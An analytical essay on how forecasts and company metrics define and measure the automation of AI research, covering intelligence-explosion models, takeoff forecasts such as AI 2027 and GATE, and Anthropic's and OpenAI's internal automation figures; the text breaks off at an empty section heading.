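The other obstacle is training time. If each new model takes three months to train from scratch, the loop can run at most four times a year. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson answers that a company can use some of its software progress to speed up training instead of making models smarter. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in half the time, provided it can still spread the work over enough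 machines.

Suppose software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. One more doubling lets the company halve the training time too, so the whole cycle goes twice as fast. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings from five to six, and progress still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the number rises from one to two, a much larger proportional increase.

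Davidson's simulation gives longer delays than the simple calculation. In one version, the pace of research doubles with every three doublings of software. Software in the model then becomes infinitely good after 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and 16 months if it takes 100 days. The simple calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as AI systems gradually took over the research. The simulation starts with research already about ten times as fast as today but training no faster. Retraining is therefore a serious obstacle mainly to an explosion that begins suddenly. The note concludes that such an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training gets shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large.

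### Why the length of a round matters

Ord defines a feedback loop's *generation time* as the time it takes to complete one cycle, and argues that economic models of AI progress neglect it. The equations in those models let every improvement feed back instantly. In practice, a company has to finish a new AI model before that model can help with the next one, so capabilities rise in steps.

A model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 shows what difference the steps make. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems take over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI systems also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the model predicts infinite speed.

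Now suppose that no round can take less than three months (an invented figure). The first four doublings take 45 months, and after that computer speed doubles every three months. That is a 16-fold increase each year, which would be extraordinary, but the speed never becomes infinite.

Ord proves this in general. If the first round takes time T₁, the second T₂ and so on, capabilities can become infinite by some date only if the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, however much each round improves them. If the sum is finite, adding even the same small amount of capability in each round leads to infinity. Rounds can keep getting shorter and still add up to an infinite time, as rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do.

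Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of the rounds can shrink towards zero. An AI system might rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) within seconds, but better methods for a model's main training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Ord describes a plausible path in which growth speeds up while AI systems shorten the rounds, holds steady at a high rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then levels off as capabilities approach a ceiling.

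This makes infinite growth less likely, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require infinite growth. Ord points out that research running ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year. The analysis weakens the case for predicting a loop's future from its present returns, and Forethought's percentages rest partly on such predictions. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on returns throughout its course, so measurements over a limited stretch can neither establish nor rule out infinite growth.

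### From chip factories to the whole of industry

A chip factory needs steel, electricity, machine tools and many other industries' products, so fully automating chip production means automating a large part of the physical economy. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages of that automation. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and factories, robots and infrastructure make copies of themselves about once a year using current physical technology. In the third stage, very small machines build structures to order using nanotechnology. Forethought uses fruit flies, which can double in number, brains included, within days, to suggest how fast production might eventually become. However, a fly's brain can't run many kinds of software, so a machine that makes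 general-purpose chips might take longer to copy itself.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also arrives at a doubling time of about a year. He uses the American government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and output were reinvested. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years, and making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result. At present, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have no workers to staff them.

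Binder's calculation includes no research. Technology stays at its 2017 level, and the economy grows by building more of what it already has. The calculation also requires AI with wider skills than an ASARA. Binder assumes AI that can do any remote job at a competitive cost, and argues that such AI could also operate robots, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction. But a system could do everything OpenAI's researchers do and still be unable to operate an excavator. It might soon develop another system that can, but someone would still have to build the excavators.

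According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, gear units used in robot joints, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, 30 times present output, though Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. Binder, however, projects that robot production will reach tens of millions a year within a few years of AI that can do all remote work. Ten million humanoids a year would require 20 times as many reducers as suppliers can now provide, though Binder doesn't expect most robots to be humanoid. He also allows for a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and then another two to double again.

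An industrial explosion could begin well before machines do everything. Binder argues that if people still had to perform one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This assumes that they can learn it. Repairing the machines that print chips takes years to learn, so a shortage of specialists could hold up growth much sooner.

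### Who gains power

Forethought also argues that the distribution of power would depend on which of the three explosions happens. Whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms could run a software explosion without much outside help, so power might end up with one country, most likely the United States, or even one company. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on chip firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought expects power to spread most widely in a full-stack explosion, which would involve mining, construction and energy companies in many countries, perhaps especially in China and the Gulf states, because they can expand their industry quickly.

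This argument treats supplying an input as a source of power, which it is as long as the supplier can refuse to sell and the customer cannot buy elsewhere. But a full-stack explosion automates the making of those inputs, including the machines that only a few firms can now build. The automated economy that Binder describes needs nothing from the rest of the world, and many countries have enough raw materials for one. A country that completed the loop at home could stop buying from the foreign firms that had helped it do so. Forethought's claim is therefore most convincing for the early years, while the leading country still depends on foreign suppliers.

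Later on, small differences in growth could matter a great deal. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output, instead of nearly all of it, doubles every 20 months. If two countries start with equal output and one doubles it every 12 months while the other takes 20, after five years the first will have grown 32-fold and the second 8-fold. Power would then go to the country most willing to hold down its people's consumption. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the industrial one.

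A software explosion concentrates power only if it puts the leader far ahead. If it slows after a thousandfold improvement, as in Forethought's bumpy scenario, rivals with enough chips may catch up before the leader can make much use of its advantage. If the software explosion is large, the leader may also have the best designs for robots and factories when the industrial phase begins. A later full-stack explosion could then start with power already concentrated, even if many countries have mines and construction firms.

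Spreading power among countries is also different from spreading it among people. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. An automated economy could supply governments with both revenue and weapons, in China or the Gulf states as much as in the United States. He notes that rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people and often do.

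## How takeoff models and forecasts define automated AI research

Forethought gives probabilities for its three loops but no dates. A forecaster who wants a date usually builds a model. For each input to AI development, the forecaster must decide whether AI systems in the model can add to it, it follows a preset path, or it is left out. These decisions set the boundary of AI research, even if nobody describes them that way and some are in footnotes.

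Many of these models describe "takeoff", the period between AI that matters a great deal and AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Forecasters also disagree about when takeoff starts and ends.

### Software, hardware and everything else

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from AI that "could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks" to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching and could do so within a year. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe. Davidson weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020.

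This endpoint is much wider than AI research. But Davidson models software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy separately, and AI gradually takes over tasks in all three. What AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run, which is a product:

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

AI systems can raise each factor. They improve software by doing software research and increase computing power per dollar by doing hardware research. They also raise output in the rest of the economy, and some of the extra output pays for larger training runs.

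Other inputs are set outside the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical guide, lists labour and total factor productivity (the general level of technology) among them, so AI in this model never speeds up research in medicine or farming. Davidson also sets the growth of human investment by hand. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up", and human effort grows by 25% a year in software research and about 17% a year in hardware research. The model does not include training data as an input.

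Davidson's best guess is that effective compute must grow 10,000-fold from the start of takeoff to the end. In the full model, this growth takes about 12 years with human investment alone, and about five when AI can also automate software research, hardware research and the wider economy.

That comparison doesn't isolate hardware, because software speeds up as well. Davidson's growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much chips and budgets contribute, though he doesn't make it himself. In his simplest calculation, with no automation by AI, human researchers double the quality of software every 2.2 years. If chips and budgets stayed the same, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 13.3 doublings, or 30 years. With better chips and bigger budgets, the same calculation gives eight years. Most of the speed therefore comes from chips and budgets, which a narrow boundary leaves out, at least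 until AI starts doing the research.

The boundary also affects how long takeoff appears to last within a single set of simulations. Across 10,000 runs, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research interval is longer because it starts earlier. Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate, so AI reaches the first 20% of research tasks when it has hardly begun to accelerate anything, and progress from there is slow at first.

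The median date for full automation in those runs is 2043. Two years after those runs, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden held compute constant and simulated only software. Davidson has therefore used both boundaries, the broad one to ask how the world reaches full automation and the narrow one to ask what software alone could do afterwards.

### AI 2027 and its fixed chips

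*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025 about a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind the later part of the story. Their first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which handles "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization". The next is a "superhuman AI researcher", which "can do the job of the best human AI researcher". At both milestones the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best people.

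In the forecast, "all the labor is automated" by the second milestone. "Labor" here means research labor, which excludes buying chips and building data centers. The forecast also assumes no increase in training compute throughout.

To estimate how much AI speeds up research, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine two versions of the leading company, one that uses AI to improve its algorithms and one that doesn't. Neither can expand its compute by more than about 1%. If the first makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as the second makes in five, its "AI R&D progress multiplier" is 5. They estimate a multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for a still better researcher, and 2,000 for a general superintelligence.

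The coder's multiplier is only 5, even though coding is expected to go about 100 times as fast, because the company still has to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

The figure of 25 depends heavily on the fixed stock of chips. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time. Drawing on a Twitter poll of 185 people and a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a thirtieth of the compute would cut progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiply this by 3 for the larger number of researchers and by 2.5 because all are as good as the best. They then roughly halve the product because copies of one system share the same blind spots, which gives 26.

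A second method, based on interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies, gives 24. A third, which multiplies separate guesses about each source of speed, gives 417, but was set aside because it "feels too high". The first two results agree, but they aren't independent, since both include the same factor of 2.5 from the same small survey.

A multiplier of 25 applies only to software progress. It excludes growth in training compute, to which Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress. They therefore take the overall speed-up to be about half the software speed-up when the multiplier is high, so a multiplier of 25 would make AI progress as a whole about 12.5 times as fast.

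The forecast dates each step by estimating how long human researchers would need for it on the same chips, then applying the multipliers. People would typically need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, 19 more to reach the better researcher and another 95 to reach superintelligence. With AI doing the work, a company that had a superhuman coder in March 2027 would have a superhuman researcher in July 2027 and a superintelligence in April 2028. The 80% interval for that last date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The long tail is partly due to holding the chips fixed, because hardware gains can't compensate if the software feedback loop stalls.

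Some critics, citing Amdahl's law, object that the steps AI can't speed up will keep the multiplier low. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also reduce the amount of slow work. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster. An AI that picked much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because the company would learn more from each one. This is a good answer for steps inside software research. Better choices would do less to improve a chip order, although a company that learned more from each experiment might need fewer chips.

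### When a company would rather lose its engineers

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the AI 2027 calculations with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). In this model, compute grows along a path set in advance, which AI progress doesn't change. The organisation states that the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

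The model's new superhuman AI researcher "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". The model reduces this to two skills, coding and "research taste", which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI counts as having fully automated AI research if it can replace the coding staff using 5% of a company's compute and match its top researchers' taste using 1%. The model does not separately represent buying expert feedback, repairing the cluster or deciding on a release. It also does not represent data separately, because it implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

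The milestone has the same name as in AI 2027 but is easier to reach. An AI still has to match the best researchers, but it no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

Adding an input can also move a forecast date. With median settings, the new model puts the old superhuman coder milestone in December 2031 instead of January 2027. About one year of the delay came from including experiment compute, which the earlier timelines model left out, and about another from slower projected growth in compute and staff. Most of the rest came from assuming less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

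Lifland then adjusts the results for what the model omits. His version gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows automated coding within three years, and he raises this to 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up hardware research, chip production and the general economy. Another reason is that companies with plenty of AI labour may choose research that needs less compute. Widening the boundary to include hardware, chip production and the economy therefore adds at most 17 percentage points. The adjustment is his judgement, and nobody has run the model with those feedback loops included.

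The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its main milestone, the Automated Coder, as arriving when a company would rather dismiss all its human software staff than give up AI for software work. This test is clever because it avoids counting tasks, but it falls short of full automation even of coding. A company may value its AI systems more than its engineers and still have work that only the engineers can do.

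By this definition, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder would need, from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

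Nobody knows the right value for such a requirement, so it is awkward for a forecast to depend on one. The AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods in its August 2026 update. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up that company's software engineers.

Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes these engineers twice as productive as they would be unaided, a gain of 1, and that this gain doubles every five months. He puts the Automated Coder at a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so he would expect the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this agreement somewhat reassuring, though the same people chose the settings for all three and admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views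 without noticing.

None of the three methods includes making chips. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, writes that accounting for automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". He acknowledges the omission and corrects for it crudely, by capping the time from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each simulation, he draws the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

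### GATE and the case for automating everything

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), includes both hardware and software research and simulates output, consumption and investment across the economy. The model limits how fast companies can expand by imposing "adjustment costs" on compute and other capital. These make it more expensive to build a given amount of capacity quickly than slowly.

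Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes a feedback loop that works through investment. Automation raises economic growth, and people reinvest part of the gain in computing infrastructure and in hardware and software research. More compute then allows AI to automate more tasks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that better software doesn't feed directly into research in GATE. It first has to raise output, and that output has to become investment, before research benefits. In Davidson's 2023 model, better software immediately increases the AI labour available for further research. This direct loop matters most to people who draw a narrow boundary around AI research and development, and GATE lacks it despite having a broad boundary. GATE also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level by default, compared with a trillionfold in Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's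 cap far too low. They write that GATE predicts a slower takeoff than Davidson's model but a somewhat earlier start.

The design fits a view that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defended in an essay for Epoch AI, that most of AI's value will come from broad automation and relatively little from research. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise it, the case has three parts:

- Research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity. Most of the rest comes from giving each worker more equipment.
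- Automating AI research wouldn't set off much of an explosion. After allowing for experiment compute and data, the returns to research effort, r, are probably near or below 1. If they start above 1 they soon fall below it, and software ends up less than ten times as efficient.
- AI research takes such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate it after most other work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually come from work other than research, and reply that automated research could still unlock enormous capabilities in a short time. On this point the two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about where the money will come from and the other about how fast AI will improve. But if the software loop is weak, the pace of improvement depends on how quickly AI can earn enough to pay for more compute, and then Erdil and Barnett's broad automation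 drives the speed as well as the value.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated r at about 4, while Davidson's latest estimate at the time was 1.2. They think Davidson gives too little credit to algorithms that make new abilities possible. His estimates start from how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. They would also consider how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new result, and sometimes no amount would be enough. Similarly, a chess grandmaster who studied for a billion years still wouldn't beat the best chess programs.

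But by December 2025 their own organisation's model gave results much closer to Erdil and Barnett's view. With Lifland's median settings, and AI improving only through better research taste, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. This isn't the same quantity as r, because coding gains and growing compute still help in the full model. Lifland has also since raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves. Even so, this is a striking change within a year for people who had been confident that r would stay well above 1.

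The third argument has held up less well. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that AI companies have strong incentives to automate their own research and easy access to the data, that the work is mostly cognitive, and that coding was already among the most affected jobs. Since then, Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has reached more than $2.5 billion in annualized revenue within nine months of its release. Research taste, the other half of the work, is harder to automate. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research taste in tasks with checkable answers. It is much less clear whether that carries over to choosing a company's research direction, where the answer may take a year to check.

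### Every occupation, or no stated boundary

Surveys of experts usually ask about something broader than AI research. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked AI academics about two milestones. According to the AI Futures Project, the median answer was 2047 for machines that can beat people at every task without help, and 2116 for the point at which every occupation could be fully automated.

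The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, it should be possible to automate every occupation. The gap may arise because people picture a surgeon or a priest when they read "occupation" and something more like a test question when they read "task". Neither date is a forecast for AI research, which is one occupation among hundreds. Experts could expect AI to automate it decades before the last of the others. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, also defines its general AI milestone in terms of whole occupations, so its dates aren't forecasts for AI research either.

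Other forecasts concern AI research but don't define where it begins and ends. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds on an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement. That could mean anything from nobody writing code or picking experiments to robots staffing the chip factory and a release without human approval. These events could be many years apart, so the odds are hard to use without knowing which one he meant. The AI Futures Project also reports that unnamed company researchers have said, in public and in private, that automated AI research is coming soon. The group gives these statements a little weight as evidence, but they don't specify how much of the pipeline has to run without people.

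METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model to a few parameters and finds its conclusions fairly robust. The model again takes compute growth as an outside input. It projects that by 2035 software will be between a thousand and a hundred million times as efficient and research output will rise 300 to 3,000 times, without AI research ever being fully automated. If that is right, the last 1% matters little for speed. But the 99% figure may look more exact than it is, because it refers to research on algorithms, which could be a modest share of everything a company must do to produce its next model.

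### Which dates describe the same event

| Forecast | What AI takes over | Held fixed, set in advance or left out | Latest date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | All cognitive tasks in the economy | Human labour and general technology follow outside paths; no data | 2043 (median) |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | All research labour on algorithms | Training compute fixed | July 2027, if a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 |
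| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Coding at one company | Compute and human staff follow outside paths | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Coding at one company | The same, with no deliberate slowdown | 60% chance by January 2030 (Halstead) |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development | Compute follows an outside path | About 2032 |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Tasks across the economy | Software efficiency capped at 10,000 times today's | 2034, according to the AI Futures Project |
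| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task, or every occupation | Nothing specified | 2047 or 2116 (medians) |

Forecast dates for automating coding can't be compared with those for automating research, because research also takes taste. The forecasts of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder and 2032 for 99% automation of research could both be right, and neither conflicts with a forecast of 2047 for automating every possible task.

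Unlike the other dates, July 2027 depends on a starting point that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed to match their story. When they published it, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Their forecast is mainly about the four months between the two milestones. The July 2027 date also isn't comparable with the AI Futures Project's later dates for a "superhuman AI researcher", because that milestone no longer requires the thirtyfold speed and numbers.

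Even the April and August 2026 forecasts differ slightly. In August the AI Futures Project made its dates conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that it hadn't been clear about this before. If a government halted training for two years, the August dates could still be right about what had been feasible, but it would be harder to judge the April dates. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the companion forecast to AI 2027, stated from the start that it assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown and no significant disruption to supply chains. The supply-chain assumption leaves chip factories outside the forecast by taking for granted that they keep working.

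Davidson's 2043 and GATE's 2034 come closest to describing the same event, because both concern cognitive work across the economy. Much of the gap comes from Davidson's older inputs. The AI Futures Project reports that, with newer data on compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which would be earlier than GATE's.

OpenAI's 2028 target for an automated AI researcher can't go in the table until it is clear how much of a researcher's work the target covers.

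## What Anthropic and OpenAI count when they measure automated research

OpenAI aims to have "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" by March 2028, and wants it to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the goal this way and reports that the company has already reached an earlier one, an automated "research intern". The intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the deadlines for both goals to a prediction that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in October 2025.

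Both definitions still require people, who define the intern's tasks and would supervise the researcher. OpenAI doesn't specify whether supervising includes choosing the research questions. Its staff currently set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI could meet its target with staff still making all of these decisions, so March 2028 isn't a date for full automation, even if AI research and development is defined narrowly. The company treats full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, as a further step, and says it doesn't yet know how to reach it safely.

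### A scale from no AI to no people

Anthropic has tried to put a percentage on its progress. On September 17, 2026, it introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI had proposed listing the tasks of a frontier AI company and tracking how much of each one AI does. Its first list has more than sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5:

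| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
| 1 | Marginal | AI helps with looking things up or polishing a text, but people work as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
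| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic calls the levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". On this scale, OpenAI's supervised researcher would need only AL4. Anthropic's version of the top level is slightly stricter than Epoch AI's. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

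### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then analyzed how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

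Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes Claude's share as "effectively nothing at the start of the year", which fits the February figure.

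A task counts as AI-led in the index when the person doing it goes from directing Claude closely to supervising it, so a rise from almost nothing to a quarter within six months does not necessarily mean that Claude took over a quarter of the research. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement in the models would have moved many of them across at once. Subtracting the 26% from the 90% leaves at least 64% of the work at exactly AL3, and some of that may be close to the line now.

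The share at AL4 could therefore reach 100% soon, with a person still approving every output. Full automation of the counted work would require all of it to be at AL5, where the August reading is zero. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 forecast continues a measured trend, but the year-end forecast depends on a trend at AL5 that does not yet exist.

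### What the 26% is a percentage of

The index's denominator is the set of model-development tasks in Anthropic's records. It excludes work not recorded there, such as research by people outside the company. It probably also excludes the work of a technician who replaces a broken part in another firm's data center. When a contractor's experts grade Claude's answers, the records may include an Anthropic employee's work managing the contract, but not the hours of grading.

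The press accounts don't list the 378 task types, so readers can't tell from them whether Anthropic counts buying data, operating hardware, procurement, safety research or management in the index.

Epoch AI's list of six categories gives some idea of what such an index might cover: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Building includes datasets as well as code. Running includes "hardware infrastructure operations", or keeping large clusters healthy and restoring them quickly after a failure. Much of a research manager's job would fit under deciding and communicating. No category covers buying chips, putting up buildings or raising money. But IT之家 describes task types that Anthropic built from its own records, so Anthropic may have adopted Epoch AI's scale without its list.

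Mint reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D in one week of July, and about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven R&D. Anthropic evidently counts safety work as AI R&D when it measures computing power. This is indirect evidence that it also includes safety work when it counts tasks, since leaving it out would be odd.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the boundary matters. Suppose the counted work is half of everything needed to produce the next model, and AI does 90% of the counted work. AI then does 45% of the whole. People do the other 55%, of which 5 points are inside the boundary and 50 outside. If AI took over the last tenth of the counted work, the company could announce full automation, although AI's share of the whole would have risen only to 50%. At the August reading of 26%, AI would do 13% of the whole under the same assumption.

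"Half of everything" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the cost, and the choice can change the result substantially. Suppose a team has ten types of task. AI leads nine that take an hour a week each, and a person leads the tenth, which takes 31 hours. AI then leads 90% of the task types but only 22.5% of the hours. If all 378 of Anthropic's most detailed task types counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. The press accounts don't explain how Anthropic weights them.

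The amount of work also changes as AI improves. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic describes how Claude made more than 800 fixes in April to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If a company's people do 100 tasks, and AI makes 35 new ones worthwhile and leads all of them, the AI-led share rises from zero to 35 out of 135, or 26%, while people still do everything they did before. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog objected to any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does.

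Some tasks may disappear instead. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can inform each other another way. A company could then fully automate its research while a few tasks on the old list remained at zero because nobody did them any more.

### Engineering, research and the computers they run on

*When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The paper does not list buying chips or paying experts for training data in either category.

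Even within engineering, Anthropic has published two figures for the share of code that Claude writes, and both can be correct because they count different code. The article puts the share at more than 80% in May 2026, counting only code that went into the company's main codebase. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, a figure that also counts scripts and experimental code.

The article also reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the gain from coding agents is more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. Kwa presents this as his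 own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

Anthropic's best research example is a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score the answers. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

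Anthropic then tested Claude's judgement. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, acting as judge, could see how the session ended and compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the answer from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which suggests it doesn't simply favour answers from Claude models. How well Claude would direct a whole day's research depends on how often researchers go wrong, which the test didn't measure.

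Anthropic argues that AI progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. People would then spend most of their time setting directions, a "single-digit fraction" of the work, while Claude did the rest. Those decisions would limit the pace if people couldn't make them as fast as Claude finished experiments. Anthropic already has a similar problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

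The article takes "enough compute" for granted, yet compute matters a great deal in its scenarios for where present trends may lead. In one, progress stalls, perhaps because chip factories and power grids can't expand fast enough. In another, AI systems build their successors, and the pace depends entirely on how much computing power is available and how quickly they find ways to use it more efficiently. So even once AI has taken over both engineering and research, the speed of progress would depend heavily on work outside both, such as expanding chip production and power supply.

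OpenAI instead compares agents' running time with human working time. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Agents accounted for 3.1 out of every 4.1 workdays, or about 76%. But an hour of an agent's running time may not be worth an hour of a researcher's, and eWeek points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The human workdays also include those of people who build infrastructure or manage projects, because OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation.

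OpenAI also sorted its agents' output, measured in tokens, into Epoch AI's categories. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. The data exclude human work, so they don't measure AI's share of the planning. Planning also takes few tokens. An agent might write a thousand lines of code to carry out a one-sentence decision, and the token count would be almost the same whether a person or an agent made that decision.

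OpenAI is cautious about using these measurements to make claims about speed. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. It expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computing power may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink.

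### Twice the speed without full automation

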